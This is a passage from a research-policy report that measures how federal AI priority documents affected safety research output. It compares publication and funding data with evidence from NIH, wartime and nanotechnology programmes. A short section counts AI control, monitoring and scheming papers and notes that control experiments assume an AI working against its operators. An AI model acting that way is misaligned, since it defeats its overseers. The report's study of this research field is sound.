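The plan also named value learning as a priority, along with security and explainability, but reward learning, the nearest of the three CSET areas, grew much less sharply than robustness or interpretability. According to Toner and Acharya, much of the reward learning work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. If making security a federal priority raised interest in attacks on AI, doing the same for value learning should have had a similar effect. The gap between robustness and reward learning opened while the White House was still endorsing both security and value learning, so the later decision to drop value learning cannot have caused it.

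Interpretability also grew quickly in the late 2010s. The United States produced the most papers, with the European Union a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law enacted in 2016, may have helped. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether it entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. If the suggestion is right, a possible legal obligation on companies influenced researchers more than a list of priorities would. DARPA's Explainable AI program was starting in the same period, which makes the American growth harder to attribute.

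*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, also finds growth since 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning. AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, while safety research roughly quadrupled. Safety's share of the field therefore at most doubled.

### After the 2019 and 2023 plans

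The LessWrong post gives the most complete yearly figures.

| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The safety share doubled in the year after the June 2019 update, but from a base of only nine papers, and it did not change in 2021. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way.

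Growth clearly sped up after 2023. Silva and Oduro also found this, with safety rising from 1.5 percent of papers in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024. The two counts are not independent, because both used DeepSeek models and cover many of the same papers. Still, a near-tripling in one year is too large to be a classification error.

From 2020 to 2023, the safety share at the three conferences grew by about 29 percent a year. If the share had kept growing at that rate, there would have been about 175 safety papers in 2024, but there were 370. The White House plan, released in May 2023, is one possible cause of the roughly 195 extra papers. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, prominent researchers were publicly warning about AI risk, and companies were hiring. Yearly counts can't show how much each of these contributed.

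Other evidence suggests that the plan's part was small. Language models gave safety researchers something new to study, and ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with yearly output up 886 percent. The 2023 plan also had a strategy on the ethical and social effects of AI, but Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers stayed at between 5 and 7 percent of the total throughout. If researchers were responding to the plan, we would expect that share to have risen too. NSF had also only just made its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards when researchers were writing papers for the 2024 conferences.

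The timing is also a problem in ETO's broader count, which is not limited to conferences. That count rose especially sharply in 2023, but the plan came out in late May, so it could have affected only the last seven months of that year.

Part of the bend also comes from the definition. A 2021 paper on fooling image classifiers would usually have been classed as reliability research. A 2024 paper by the same person on fooling chatbots would count as safety research, though the question had hardly changed. The change is partly redirection and partly relabelling, because the researcher is applying existing expertise to new experiments. ETO's definition includes both papers, which is probably one reason its series rises less steeply.

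The 2025 AI Action Plan has had no visible effect so far. Researchers submitted papers for both 2026 conferences after the plan came out, and the share of papers on safety rose by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points the year before. The July 2026 memo, which dropped the subject, came too late to affect any of these figures.

### The United States beside other countries

If federal documents drew American researchers toward AI safety, safety research should have grown faster in the United States than elsewhere, relative to each country's total AI research. ETO's current data suggest the opposite. The table compares ETO's figures for yearly output in 2019 and 2024 in all AI research, AI safety, and adversarial machine learning, its closest category to adversarial robustness.

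| Country | All AI | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +35% | +66% | −9% |
| China | +119% | +365% | +105% |
| India | +212% | +1,481% | +395% |
| United Kingdom | +48% | +119% | +23% |
| Germany | +43% | +139% | −13% |
| Canada | +43% | +137% | +42% |
| Japan | +14% | +130% | +12% |

Safety's share of national AI research rose by about 23 percent in the United States over these five years. It rose by 48 percent in Britain and 67 percent in Germany, and more than doubled in China.

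The United States started from a higher level, which makes rapid percentage growth harder. Over the whole period, about 4.5 percent of its AI articles were on safety, compared with 3.9 percent in Germany, 3.2 percent in Britain and 1.5 percent in China. But the higher starting level does not fully explain the difference in growth. Assuming linear growth in each country, annual output of safety articles rose by about 1,000 in the United States and about 1,500 in China between 2019 and 2024.

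The figures for adversarial machine learning are harder to reconcile with a strong effect. Security against attack was the most consistent safety priority in the federal documents, and DARPA funded research on it through GARD during these years. American output on the subject still fell by 9 percent while American AI research grew by 35 percent, so its share of that research fell by about a third. It might have fallen further without federal support. Some of the researchers may also have moved to attacks on chatbots and described them in words that lead ETO's classifier to assign the papers to other subjects. Germany had a similar decline, which suggests that the cause was not specific to American policy.

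None of these countries is an ideal comparison. Most had AI strategies of their own. Foreign researchers can also read American documents, as the 2016 McGill news item on DARPA's call illustrates, so a White House plan might have raised interest everywhere. ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese, and it counts a paper with authors in two countries fully for both. Still, these problems would have to be large to hide a strong American effect.

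### What the papers say about funding

NSF requires its grantees to credit it, so paper acknowledgments are a good place to look for federal funding. For the LessWrong post, researchers searched about 2,300 safety papers for the names on a list of safety organizations and funders. They found that 120 papers, about 5 percent, credited Open Philanthropy, and 10 credited the next most credited philanthropic funder. The post includes no figure for NSF, DARPA or any other federal agency.

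About 600 of the papers, roughly a quarter, had a link to at least one organization on the list. That share has fallen from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the specialist safety organizations. Federal grants may support many of them, but universities, companies and foreign governments may too.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analyzed funding data for AI research in general, using 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public or non-profit funders supported 51 percent, companies supported about 10 percent, and the rest named no funder. At ICLR and ICML, which publish much of the safety research, only 36 percent credited a public or non-profit funder and 53 percent named no funder. The 36 percent includes papers funded by foreign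 governments and charities, so if safety papers are funded like other papers at these conferences, the share that credits a US agency is probably well below that.

Missing funding data are a problem for every study of this kind. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, used data on 104.9 million papers from all fields, of which 86.9 million listed no funder. They concluded that they could not compare funders directly. Some authors forget to credit a grant, and databases miss some of the credits that authors do include. Support such as free computing or access to a company's model often goes unrecorded.

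Papers that name no funder make NSF's share uncertain. Suppose that of 100 safety papers, 20 credit NSF, 30 credit only other funders and 50 name no funder. NSF's share is 20 percent if it funded none of those 50, and 40 percent if it funded them at the same rate as the papers that do name a funder.

In *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, Batalis looked at 15 fast-growing clusters of research on AI and biology. Only about a third of the papers had funding data, but NSF and the National Institutes of Health had funded thousands of those. The same method would work for clusters on robustness and interpretability, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

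Company authors are easier to find, and their share depends on the definition of safety. In ETO's broad count, the ten most active companies account for at most 3 percent of articles. Among the safety papers in the LessWrong post, Google DeepMind has an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which is about 10 percent of the total if no paper is counted twice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI and splits the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. From January 2020 to March 2025, companies received 37 percent of the credit for safety and reliability research at the institutions it covers, compared with 29 percent for generative AI as a whole. Companies are therefore most prominent in research on the newest systems, which academics most often lack access to.

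Even perfect acknowledgments would show who paid for a paper, but not whether it would have been written without the funding. For example, a professor with an NSF grant on robotics may credit it in an interpretability paper that a student would have written anyway.

### Control research

Control hardly appears in these counts. Silva and Oduro found two papers mainly about control among their 2,182 safety papers, compared with 761 on interpretability. The LessWrong post found nine among 2,328, compared with 657 on interpretability. Adding papers on two closely related subjects, monitoring and scheming and deception, brings the total to 34 in the first count and 96 in the second.

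The true numbers are certainly higher. Each paper went into a single category, so a control experiment might be filed under red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Much safety research also appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. The categories are also imprecise. The two counts have 127 and 298 papers on adversarial robustness, and part of that gap may come from how each count sorted its papers, though the LessWrong post also covers two more years, 2019 and 2026. The difference between two control papers and nine means little because the numbers are so small.

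Research on robustness and interpretability was growing when the White House named those subjects or soon afterward, but control drew almost no visible response at the three machine learning conferences in its first years as a federal priority. The 2016 plan asked for ways to confine and monitor AI systems, and the 2019 update asked for better containment. From 2019 to 2022, the conferences accepted only 114 papers on all safety subjects combined, and adversarial robustness was the largest of those subjects. Specialists began to treat control as a field of its own only around 2023, when language models had become capable enough for realistic experiments.

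No study seems to have measured how much control research credits a federal agency, or whether any of it followed from a federal document. To measure this, researchers would need to collect preprints and reports as well as conference papers, and have people read the full text. They should count papers that meet DARPA's broad definition separately from those that meet the specialists' narrower one. For the narrow definition, they could check whether the experiment assumes that the AI system may be working against its operators, because that assumption is harder to add to an old project than the word "control."

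The researchers would then match authors to federal award records, including awards the authors did not acknowledge, and compare each author's work before and after an award. Teams whose AI Forge proposals narrowly failed and scientists abroad who cannot apply could serve as comparison groups.

The study would have to wait until the field is larger, because if major conferences accepted five control papers one year and ten the next, the increase could easily be chance. But researchers could already choose which dates to compare, since the White House named control as a priority in July 2025 and left it out of the budget memo a year later. If such documents affect the field, control research should first grow relative to safety subjects that neither document named, and then lose some of that relative gain.

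## Natural experiments: how far targeted money changes what scientists study

When publication counts can't separate cause from coincidence, economists use natural experiments, which rely on an event outside researchers' control. Much of this work is about biomedicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, keeps detailed records of who applied for which grants. These studies estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new subject, and they offer some evidence on whether an agency responds to official statements that come with no money. None of them tests the effect of a federal document about AI.

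### The price of a small change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied what happens when NIH sets money aside for a subject. Most applicants to NIH propose whatever they like and compete in open rounds. NIH also publishes requests for applications on specific subjects, each with its own budget and reviewers. Myers compared these requests with the past work of the roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one request. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

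To measure how far each call was from each scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. The algorithm gives each topic in a document a score based on how often it appears there, then multiplies that score by the square root of 1/*f*, where *f* is the topic's frequency across all documents, to get the topic's weight. To compare two documents, it multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Rare topics therefore count for much more than common ones. If "cells" is 100 times as common as "Zika virus," and two abstracts use both terms equally often, "Zika virus" adds 100 times as much to their similarity as "cells" does.

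Myers measured how close scientists' next projects are to their previous ones and used one standard deviation as his unit of distance. He estimated that shifting a scientist's work by one unit takes about four times the usual funding. In the abstract of an early draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the cost at an extra $1 million a year and described the shift as "a qualitatively small difference."

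One of Myers's examples shows how small the change in topic is. If a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be closely related to its past work. A trial in rhesus monkeys of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. Myers estimates that the team would be equally willing to do the dengue trial with ordinary funding or the HIV-related trial with four times as much. Most outsiders would consider both trials the same kind of work.

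Money attracts applicants, but much less than familiarity with the subject does. Across several estimates by Myers, which allow for more money also attracting more rivals, one standard deviation of similarity between a scientist's work and a call raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as one standard deviation of money. The response is also concentrated among specialists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call on a new subject therefore draws mostly people who already work on something close to it. The winners of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards fit that pattern, since many seem to have worked on safety before.

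NIH's targeted grants were about 9 percent larger than its open ones in their first year, or 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Both figures are far below a fourfold premium. Applicants to targeted calls won slightly less often, 47 percent of the time compared with 50 percent for open grants. Scientists would therefore have little reason to move far from their current research topics.

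Myers's estimate of the price could be too high or too low. NIH staff told him that they often use targeted calls to fund subjects on which the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those subjects because they were dull or unlikely to work. If so, part of the fourfold premium compensated them for taking on unattractive subjects, and moving scientists to a popular one such as interpretability would cost less. But Myers measured movement from the text of grant applications, so if some applicants were only relabelling their work, real redirection costs more than he estimated.

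Targeted money may still be well spent. Myers found that its extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists apply for it. Applicants to targeted calls and open rounds had nearly identical records before applying, with about 17 papers each as first or last author. Afterward, applicants to targeted calls averaged 10.3 such papers and applicants to open rounds 9.0. He found no clear difference in the standing of the journals where winners of each type of grant published. So an agency that issues a call on AI control might get good work for its money even if few scientists changed subject.

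### When a scientist moves

The model behind these estimates is simple. A scientist compares what the targeted call offers with what ordinary applications offer, and moves if the difference is greater than the switching cost, which is what the scientist loses in time, output or standing by changing subject. In algebra, the scientist moves if

*p*₁*A*₁ − *p*₀*A*₀ > *C*

where *A*₁ is the size of the targeted award, *p*₁ is the chance of winning it, *A*₀ and *p*₀ are the same for an ordinary grant, and *C* is the switching cost in dollars. Myers's own version is more elaborate. It makes *C* depend on the distance between the scientist's past work and the call, and *p*₁ on how many rivals the scientist expects.

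Suppose an ordinary computer science grant is worth $600,000 and a professor has a 25 percent chance of winning one. The expected value of applying is $150,000. An agency then offers $1 million grants for interpretability, and the professor has a 20 percent chance of winning one. The expected value of applying for that grant is $200,000, which is $50,000 more than for the ordinary grant.

A professor who already studies how image classifiers work might lose $20,000 worth of time by adapting, and would apply. A database professor might need most of a year to learn the subject, at a cost of $120,000, and would apply only if the agency offered more than $1.35 million. But a larger award attracts more rivals. If they cut the chance of winning to 15 percent, the agency would have to offer more than $1.8 million.

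Enthusiasm changes the result as much as money does. If the database professor is excited enough about interpretability to value the switch at $80,000, the net cost falls to $40,000, and the original $1 million award is enough. If the professor valued it at more than $120,000, they would switch without a funding call. This is one way a subject can grow quickly before any agency funds it, as robustness did around 2017.

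A priority document has no award attached, so it can only change what people expect. Suppose a memo leads both professors to expect a one-in-ten chance of a call like this one. Preparing for it is then worth a tenth of $50,000, or $5,000, which is less than either professor's switching cost, so both would do better to wait and see whether the call appears. Only people whose switching cost is close to zero would gain by preparing early, and they are also the people who can most easily relabel what they already do.

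### The pivot penalty

Researchers who change subject may later find their work less well received. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work across millions of papers and patents. For papers, it compared the mix of journals that a new paper cited with the mix its author had cited before. The measure ranges from no pivot, when an author cites the same journals in the same proportions, to a maximum pivot, when all the journals are different.

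Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent ranked in the most cited 5 percent of their field and year, compared with only 2.2 percent of papers with the largest pivots. The penalty for larger pivots has grown over the past five decades. It also holds for researchers at different career stages and with different kinds of funding, so a grant does not seem to remove it.

A gap like this could arise because people whose work is going badly are more likely to change subject. To account for this, Hill and colleagues looked at events that researchers had not chosen. Some scientists had built on a paper that a journal later retracted, which pushed them to look for something else to study. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists from many fields to a single problem. The penalty appeared in both cases. COVID-19 papers received a lot of attention overall, but those by scientists from more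 distant fields had less impact than those by scientists who had already been working in related fields.

The pandemic is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it showed that many scientists will change subject within months if a problem is urgent enough. A memo on research priorities creates far less urgency. If one did start a rush into AI control, many of the first papers by newcomers would probably be weak.

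The size of the penalty is open to dispute. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data and the breadth of the framework but thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the result, and questioned measuring the distance of a pivot by journals instead of fields. Timing matters for a young subject like AI control, because a researcher who moved into it in 2023 had few colleagues to cite the work, and a low early citation count would be weak evidence of its eventual value.

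Scientists care about citations when deciding whether to move, so the citation penalty is a fair estimate of part of what they lose by moving. But citations are the wrong measure for an agency that wants more people to work on a neglected problem, and it may reasonably accept a lower average impact in return.

### Whether words without money move an agency

The closest test of a priority document comes from congressional requests to NIH. In the reports that accompany annual spending laws, congressional committees often urge NIH to support research on a particular disease. These requests, known as soft earmarks, do not bind the agency. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) asked whether NIH acts on them anyway.

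They followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008, including cystic fibrosis, Huntington's disease and spina bifida, according to a summary by NYU Stern, the business school where Hegde teaches. For each disease, they tracked how much patient groups lobbied, whether Congress mentioned it, and how much NIH spent on it. They measured spending by searching grant records for disease names, and checked the results against NIH's own figures for 33 diseases in 2008.

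Lobbying was associated with more soft earmarks, and NIH appeared to respond to the earmarks with money, mainly through targeted calls rather than through grants for which scientists propose their own subjects. NYU Stern estimates the overall effect of lobbying and earmarks at 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Since rare diseases receive less than a third of NIH's grants, the effect is less than 5 percent of all NIH grants.

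So official statements can influence an agency modestly, through the same kind of funding call that a White House memo would have to prompt. But the calls are usually broader than the request. Myers describes how Congress asked for research on the Zika virus during the 2016–2017 outbreak. NIH included Zika vaccines in a call titled "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens," which also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. A scientist could therefore win that money without ever working on Zika. Similarly, an agency could respond to a memo on interpretability with a call for "trustworthy AI" and give most of the awards to other topics.

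A White House document probably has less influence than the soft earmarks Hegde and Sampat studied. The members of Congress who write soft earmarks also decide NIH's budget, while the White House cannot appropriate money. Hegde told the *Wall Street Journal* that "NIH has to pay attention to what the appropriators in Congress want" (reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014). A soft earmark also names one disease, often year after year and with an organized patient group behind it. The September 2025 memo, by contrast, put interpretability in a long list of technologies, and the next memo dropped it.

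It is also hard to tell from the study how much of the effect came from the request and how much from the reasons for it. Lobbying worked best after a scientific advance or a rise in deaths from the disease, and either could have led NIH to spend more without any prompting. Federal AI plans raise the same problem, because the events that prompt a plan could also change what researchers study.

It would help to know whether announcements inviting work on a subject change what scientists study when even the agency sets aside no money for it. NIH issues announcements of this kind, but Myers left them out of his analysis because their format varies too much.

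### What happened when the government restricted stem cell research

Evidence on funding restrictions is useful because the White House has recently been lowering the priority of interpretability and control. In 1998 American scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2000 NIH announced that it would fund work on existing lines of these cells and asked for proposals. The new Bush administration put the proposals on hold. In August 2001 it surprised most observers with a compromise that let federal grants pay for research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. States and private donors could fund research on any line.

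*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report of June 2001. For comparison, it did the same for 56 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in the same year, and both spread abroad at a similar rate, but no government restricted RNA interference.

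The comparison works as follows, with invented numbers.

| Yearly citations from | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| American authors, to stem cell papers | 100 | 160 |
| Foreign authors, to stem cell papers | 100 | 250 |
| American authors, to RNA interference papers | 100 | 200 |
| Foreign authors, to RNA interference papers | 100 | 200 |

In this example, American and foreign scientists kept pace with each other on RNA interference. Without the policy, we would expect them to have kept pace on stem cells too, which would have meant 250 American citations. The actual number was 160, a shortfall of 90, or 36 percent. A simple count would miss this shortfall because American stem cell research still grew by 60 percent.

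Furman and colleagues estimate that the actual shortfall was 35 to 40 percent. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered unevenly between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities caught up almost completely, and those who worked with foreign partners lost less ground than those who didn't. Private money seems to explain much of this. Harvard and other leading universities raised large sums from donors, and private funding probably came close to matching federal funding in those years. State money arrived too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005.

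A federal condition on funding therefore changed a field's direction substantially, but only temporarily for researchers with other options. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a policy most often when the subject is popular, when other money is available, and when they disagree with the reasons for the policy. AI safety meets at least the first two conditions. If agencies cut their funding for interpretability, groups with ties to companies or foundations would probably carry on, and groups at less prominent universities would have more difficulty.

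The stem cell policy, however, was much stronger than a memo. It barred scientists from using certain materials with federal money, and a laboratory that worked on both approved and unapproved cells had to keep the two physically separate. The July 2026 memo omitted interpretability and control but did not forbid any research.

The method also follows only research that builds on a small set of older papers, so it misses scientists who moved to unconnected work. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor way to study moves into entirely new fields. The policy is also hard to classify, because it restricted research compared with what scientists had expected but opened the first clear route to federal grants for work on these cells.

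They considered comparing work on embryonic stem cells with work on other stem cells, from adults or animals, but decided against it because scientists who could not get the embryonic cells they wanted might switch to the others. Many laboratories used both. A similar study of AI research that compared interpretability papers with papers on, say, testing language models for harmful answers would have the same weakness, since a group that lost money for one could easily move to the other.

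### Funding cuts, careers and company money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to researchers when federal money for their field suddenly falls. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to data on patents, publications and careers. They focused on large, temporary cuts in the narrow field where a researcher already worked, because such cuts are unlikely to reflect anything the researcher did.

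After a cut in federal funding, the affected researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be better and more basic than average. The additional patents tended to be less important, and more of them belonged to companies. Private funding rose at the same time and replaced part of the lost federal money. The cut therefore changed what researchers produced, partly because companies funded more of the work and kept more of the results for themselves.

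This suggests that federal money matters to AI safety research even though companies already fund much of it. If companies replaced federal grants for interpretability, the field might keep most of its researchers but publish less of its basic work. But AI companies have often published their safety research, and a method for inspecting a model is harder to profit from than a drug or a device. Babina and colleagues also studied funding cuts, and new money may not have the opposite effect. Researchers who lose a grant already have a laboratory and students to support, so they may respond more strongly than researchers offered a grant they had not planned on.

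Students and junior staff are the most exposed to funding gaps. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham and colleagues studied laboratories that depended on a single main NIH grant and waited more than 30 days for its renewal. The interruption raised by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, the chance that people working there would no longer have a job in the United States. Affected workers who stayed in the country earned about 20 percent less than their peers, and trainees and other non-faculty staff had the largest losses. These grants were only late, whereas NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards have no successor program and will leave a longer gap.

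### From medicine to machine learning

A machine learning researcher can probably change subject more easily than a biologist. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and much of this equipment suits only one kind of experiment. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) also describes researchers' adjustment costs as large, citing both Myers and Baruffaldi and Gaessler's newer study of scientists who lost equipment in laboratory accidents. In machine learning, the processors that train an image classifier can also run an interpretability experiment on a language model. Software is often free, and a project may take months where a biomedical one takes years, so a failed attempt wastes less time and money.

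But equipment is only part of what makes switching hard. A scientist who moves also gives up specialized knowledge, a network of colleagues and often a preferred kind of problem, and a computer scientist has as much of these to lose as a biologist. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty in nearly every field they examined, so short projects and cheap tools do not seem to eliminate it. Limited access to companies' models is another barrier, and most biologists face nothing like it, since a virologist, for example, can usually obtain the virus.

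Competition from companies matters more in machine learning than in most of biomedicine. In the model, a company's offer acts like a larger *p*₀*A*₀ because it raises the value of the alternative, so an agency has to pay more to change what someone studies. A student who could earn several times a stipend at an AI company will not be swayed by a slightly better stipend for studying AI control. But some of those companies are hiring people to work on safety, which gives students a reason to learn the subject whether or not an agency funds it. Both effects give a federal grant less influence than it would have in a field where NIH provides most of the funding.

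Myers estimates that it takes about $1 million to move one scientist's work by one standard deviation. For a machine learning researcher, a step of that size might mean going from explaining image classifiers to explaining language models. If DARPA's AI Forge program spends $15 million a year on awards, which is possible but not confirmed, it would move about 15 scientists that far at Myers's price, or about 60 if switching costs only a quarter as much in machine learning. Neither number is a forecast, because no one has measured the price outside biomedicine. Even 60 scientists would be fewer than one for every two of the 129 institutions that joined the program's forum.

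Students who have not yet chosen a subject are probably the easiest people to redirect. They have no publications to build on and no reputation to protect, so they lose almost nothing by switching. All of Myers's estimates are for scientists with a research record, and the American Economic Association stresses in its summary that changing direction is hard for those who "have begun their careers." By this reasoning, an agency that wanted more people in AI control would do better to fund doctoral students for five years than to offer professors one-year awards. None of these studies tests that directly, since none compares students who received a fellowship in a named subject with similar students who just missed one.

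## Earlier national research initiatives in computing, nanotechnology and wartime science

The US government has sometimes tried to move a whole field of research at once, as with the wartime research effort of 1940 to 1945, DARPA's Strategic Computing program of 1983 to 1993, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000. The evidence of lasting change is strongest for the wartime effort. Strategic Computing missed its main goal but trained people and improved speech recognition. Federal spending on nanotechnology quadrupled in nine years, but some of that growth may have been existing chemistry and materials science under a new name.

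### Wartime research

In June 1940 prominent scientists persuaded President Roosevelt that the American military was technologically behind and that civilian researchers could help. Roosevelt set up a committee under Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT, and a year later expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, put its total spending at over $536 million, or nearly $8 billion in 2020 dollars, across more than 2,500 contracts.

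The federal government had never paid for research on this scale. OSRD had to invent the research contract, under which it bought a laboratory's effort on a problem rather than a finished product. Much of the work took place in university buildings, and OSRD covered the universities' overhead. Some of these laboratories became very large. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

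Many of these scientists changed the questions they worked on. Medical researchers, for example, turned to military problems such as malaria and the effects of oxygen deprivation. But the armed services supplied the problems and were waiting to use the results, and most scientists took part because they wanted to help win the war. OSRD concentrated on applying existing basic science, so its record is a better guide to building a known kind of safeguard quickly than to finding out how a neural network works.

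Gross and Sampat also studied patenting and employment after the war. *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a summary of their work by the think tank ITIF, reports that they grouped patents into clusters, each a technology in a particular region, and calculated the share of each cluster's patents that OSRD had funded. Clusters with twice the share had about 30 percent more patents by 1970 and more than twice as many high-tech manufacturing jobs in 1980.

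Suppose OSRD funded 5 percent of the electronics patents in one region and 10 percent in another. If the first region produced 100 electronics patents in 1970, we would expect about 130 in the second.

This assumes that the two regions were otherwise alike, which is doubtful. OSRD looked for the most capable contractors and spent 90 percent of its money in ten states, so the regions it favored may have had better prospects anyway. The military also kept buying electronics throughout the Cold War, which could explain part of the growth. Patents and factory jobs also measure industrial activity rather than what professors chose to study. In a later paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat themselves warn against generalizing too far from the war.

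### Strategic Computing

DARPA started Strategic Computing in 1983 to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. It planned to develop better chips, faster computers and AI software together, then combine them in three military systems: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle planner for the Navy. Roland and Shiman (2002) found in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the program in total. DARPA commissioned their history but stopped paying for it before they had finished, and they never got full access to the agency's records.

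The program's share of federal AI research funding depends on what counts as AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives total federal AI funding for 1986 as $136 million without Strategic Computing and $252 million with it, which would make the program's share 46 percent. But the $116 million difference equals DARPA's allocation for the entire program that year, including chips and computer design. Roland and Shiman put the program's AI research budget at $19.8 million. If only that amount is added to the $136 million, the program's share is about 13 percent. The military systems also used AI, so the true share was probably between these two figures.

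University AI groups gained students and equipment. Since the 1960s DARPA had given most of its AI money to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. By the late 1980s, its computing program included 28 schools. In 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. Some of them would have found other funding, so the program added fewer graduates than these figures imply. About 60 percent of the money went to companies, which were competing for the same students. During the boom in expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning), companies lured students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000.

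Congress cut defense research in 1985, and new deficit rules forced further cuts soon afterward. In 1987 DARPA hired Jacob Schwartz to direct its computing office. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed. When Carnegie Mellon researchers showed him three years of progress on speech, language and driverless vehicles, he told them he saw no new ideas. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

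By then the program's leaders were losing interest in machine intelligence. Stephen Squires, who ran its work on computer design, had set out to build machines for AI but became more interested in raw speed, and DARPA moved its attention to supercomputers for science. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed." The program was meant to redirect a field, but its own priorities changed, as the White House's AI priorities did between September 2025 and July 2026.

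The results were mixed. Expert systems never became the general-purpose tool that DARPA wanted, and computer vision was too weak for the Army's vehicle, which DARPA canceled. But the Navy's planner worked, and by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours.

Speech recognition did especially well, partly because of how DARPA tested it. DARPA and its researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and DARPA held yearly evaluations with the agency that later became NIST. According to the National Research Council, groups from around the world took part, including some at AT&T and Cambridge University that were not DARPA contractors, and everyone quickly adopted the methods that worked best. The tests thus influenced researchers DARPA was not paying. Critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of ideas people tried, which would be a serious drawback in a field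 as young as AI control.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers, where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. A nanometer is about the width of ten hydrogen atoms. Staff from several agencies began meeting informally in 1996 to coordinate their nanotechnology research. The group drafted a plan in 1999, and President Clinton made it a national initiative in his budget request for fiscal year 2001.

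According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), Congress provided $464 million for the initiative in its first year. Annual funding peaked at $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015. Funding over the 15 years totaled $20.9 billion. The initiative's own *Nanotechnology Facts* puts the total at more than $25 billion, including the 2018 request.

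Of the three initiatives, the nanotechnology initiative most resembles the federal AI plans because it has no fund of its own. Its budget is the sum of what each agency reports spending on nanotechnology. A 2003 law set up a national program and authorized funding for five agencies. Those authorizations ended after fiscal year 2008, and Congress had not renewed them by late 2015, but funding still rose for two years after they ended. The law left out the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, which continued to take part.

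This way of counting makes relabelling easy. If an agency reclassifies $50 million of its existing polymer chemistry as nanotechnology, the national total rises by $50 million without any new research. The definition is broad enough to allow this. The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006) traces the field to earlier discoveries in physics and chemistry, and notes that NIH had to clarify the definition because so much ordinary biomedical research already involved very small structures.

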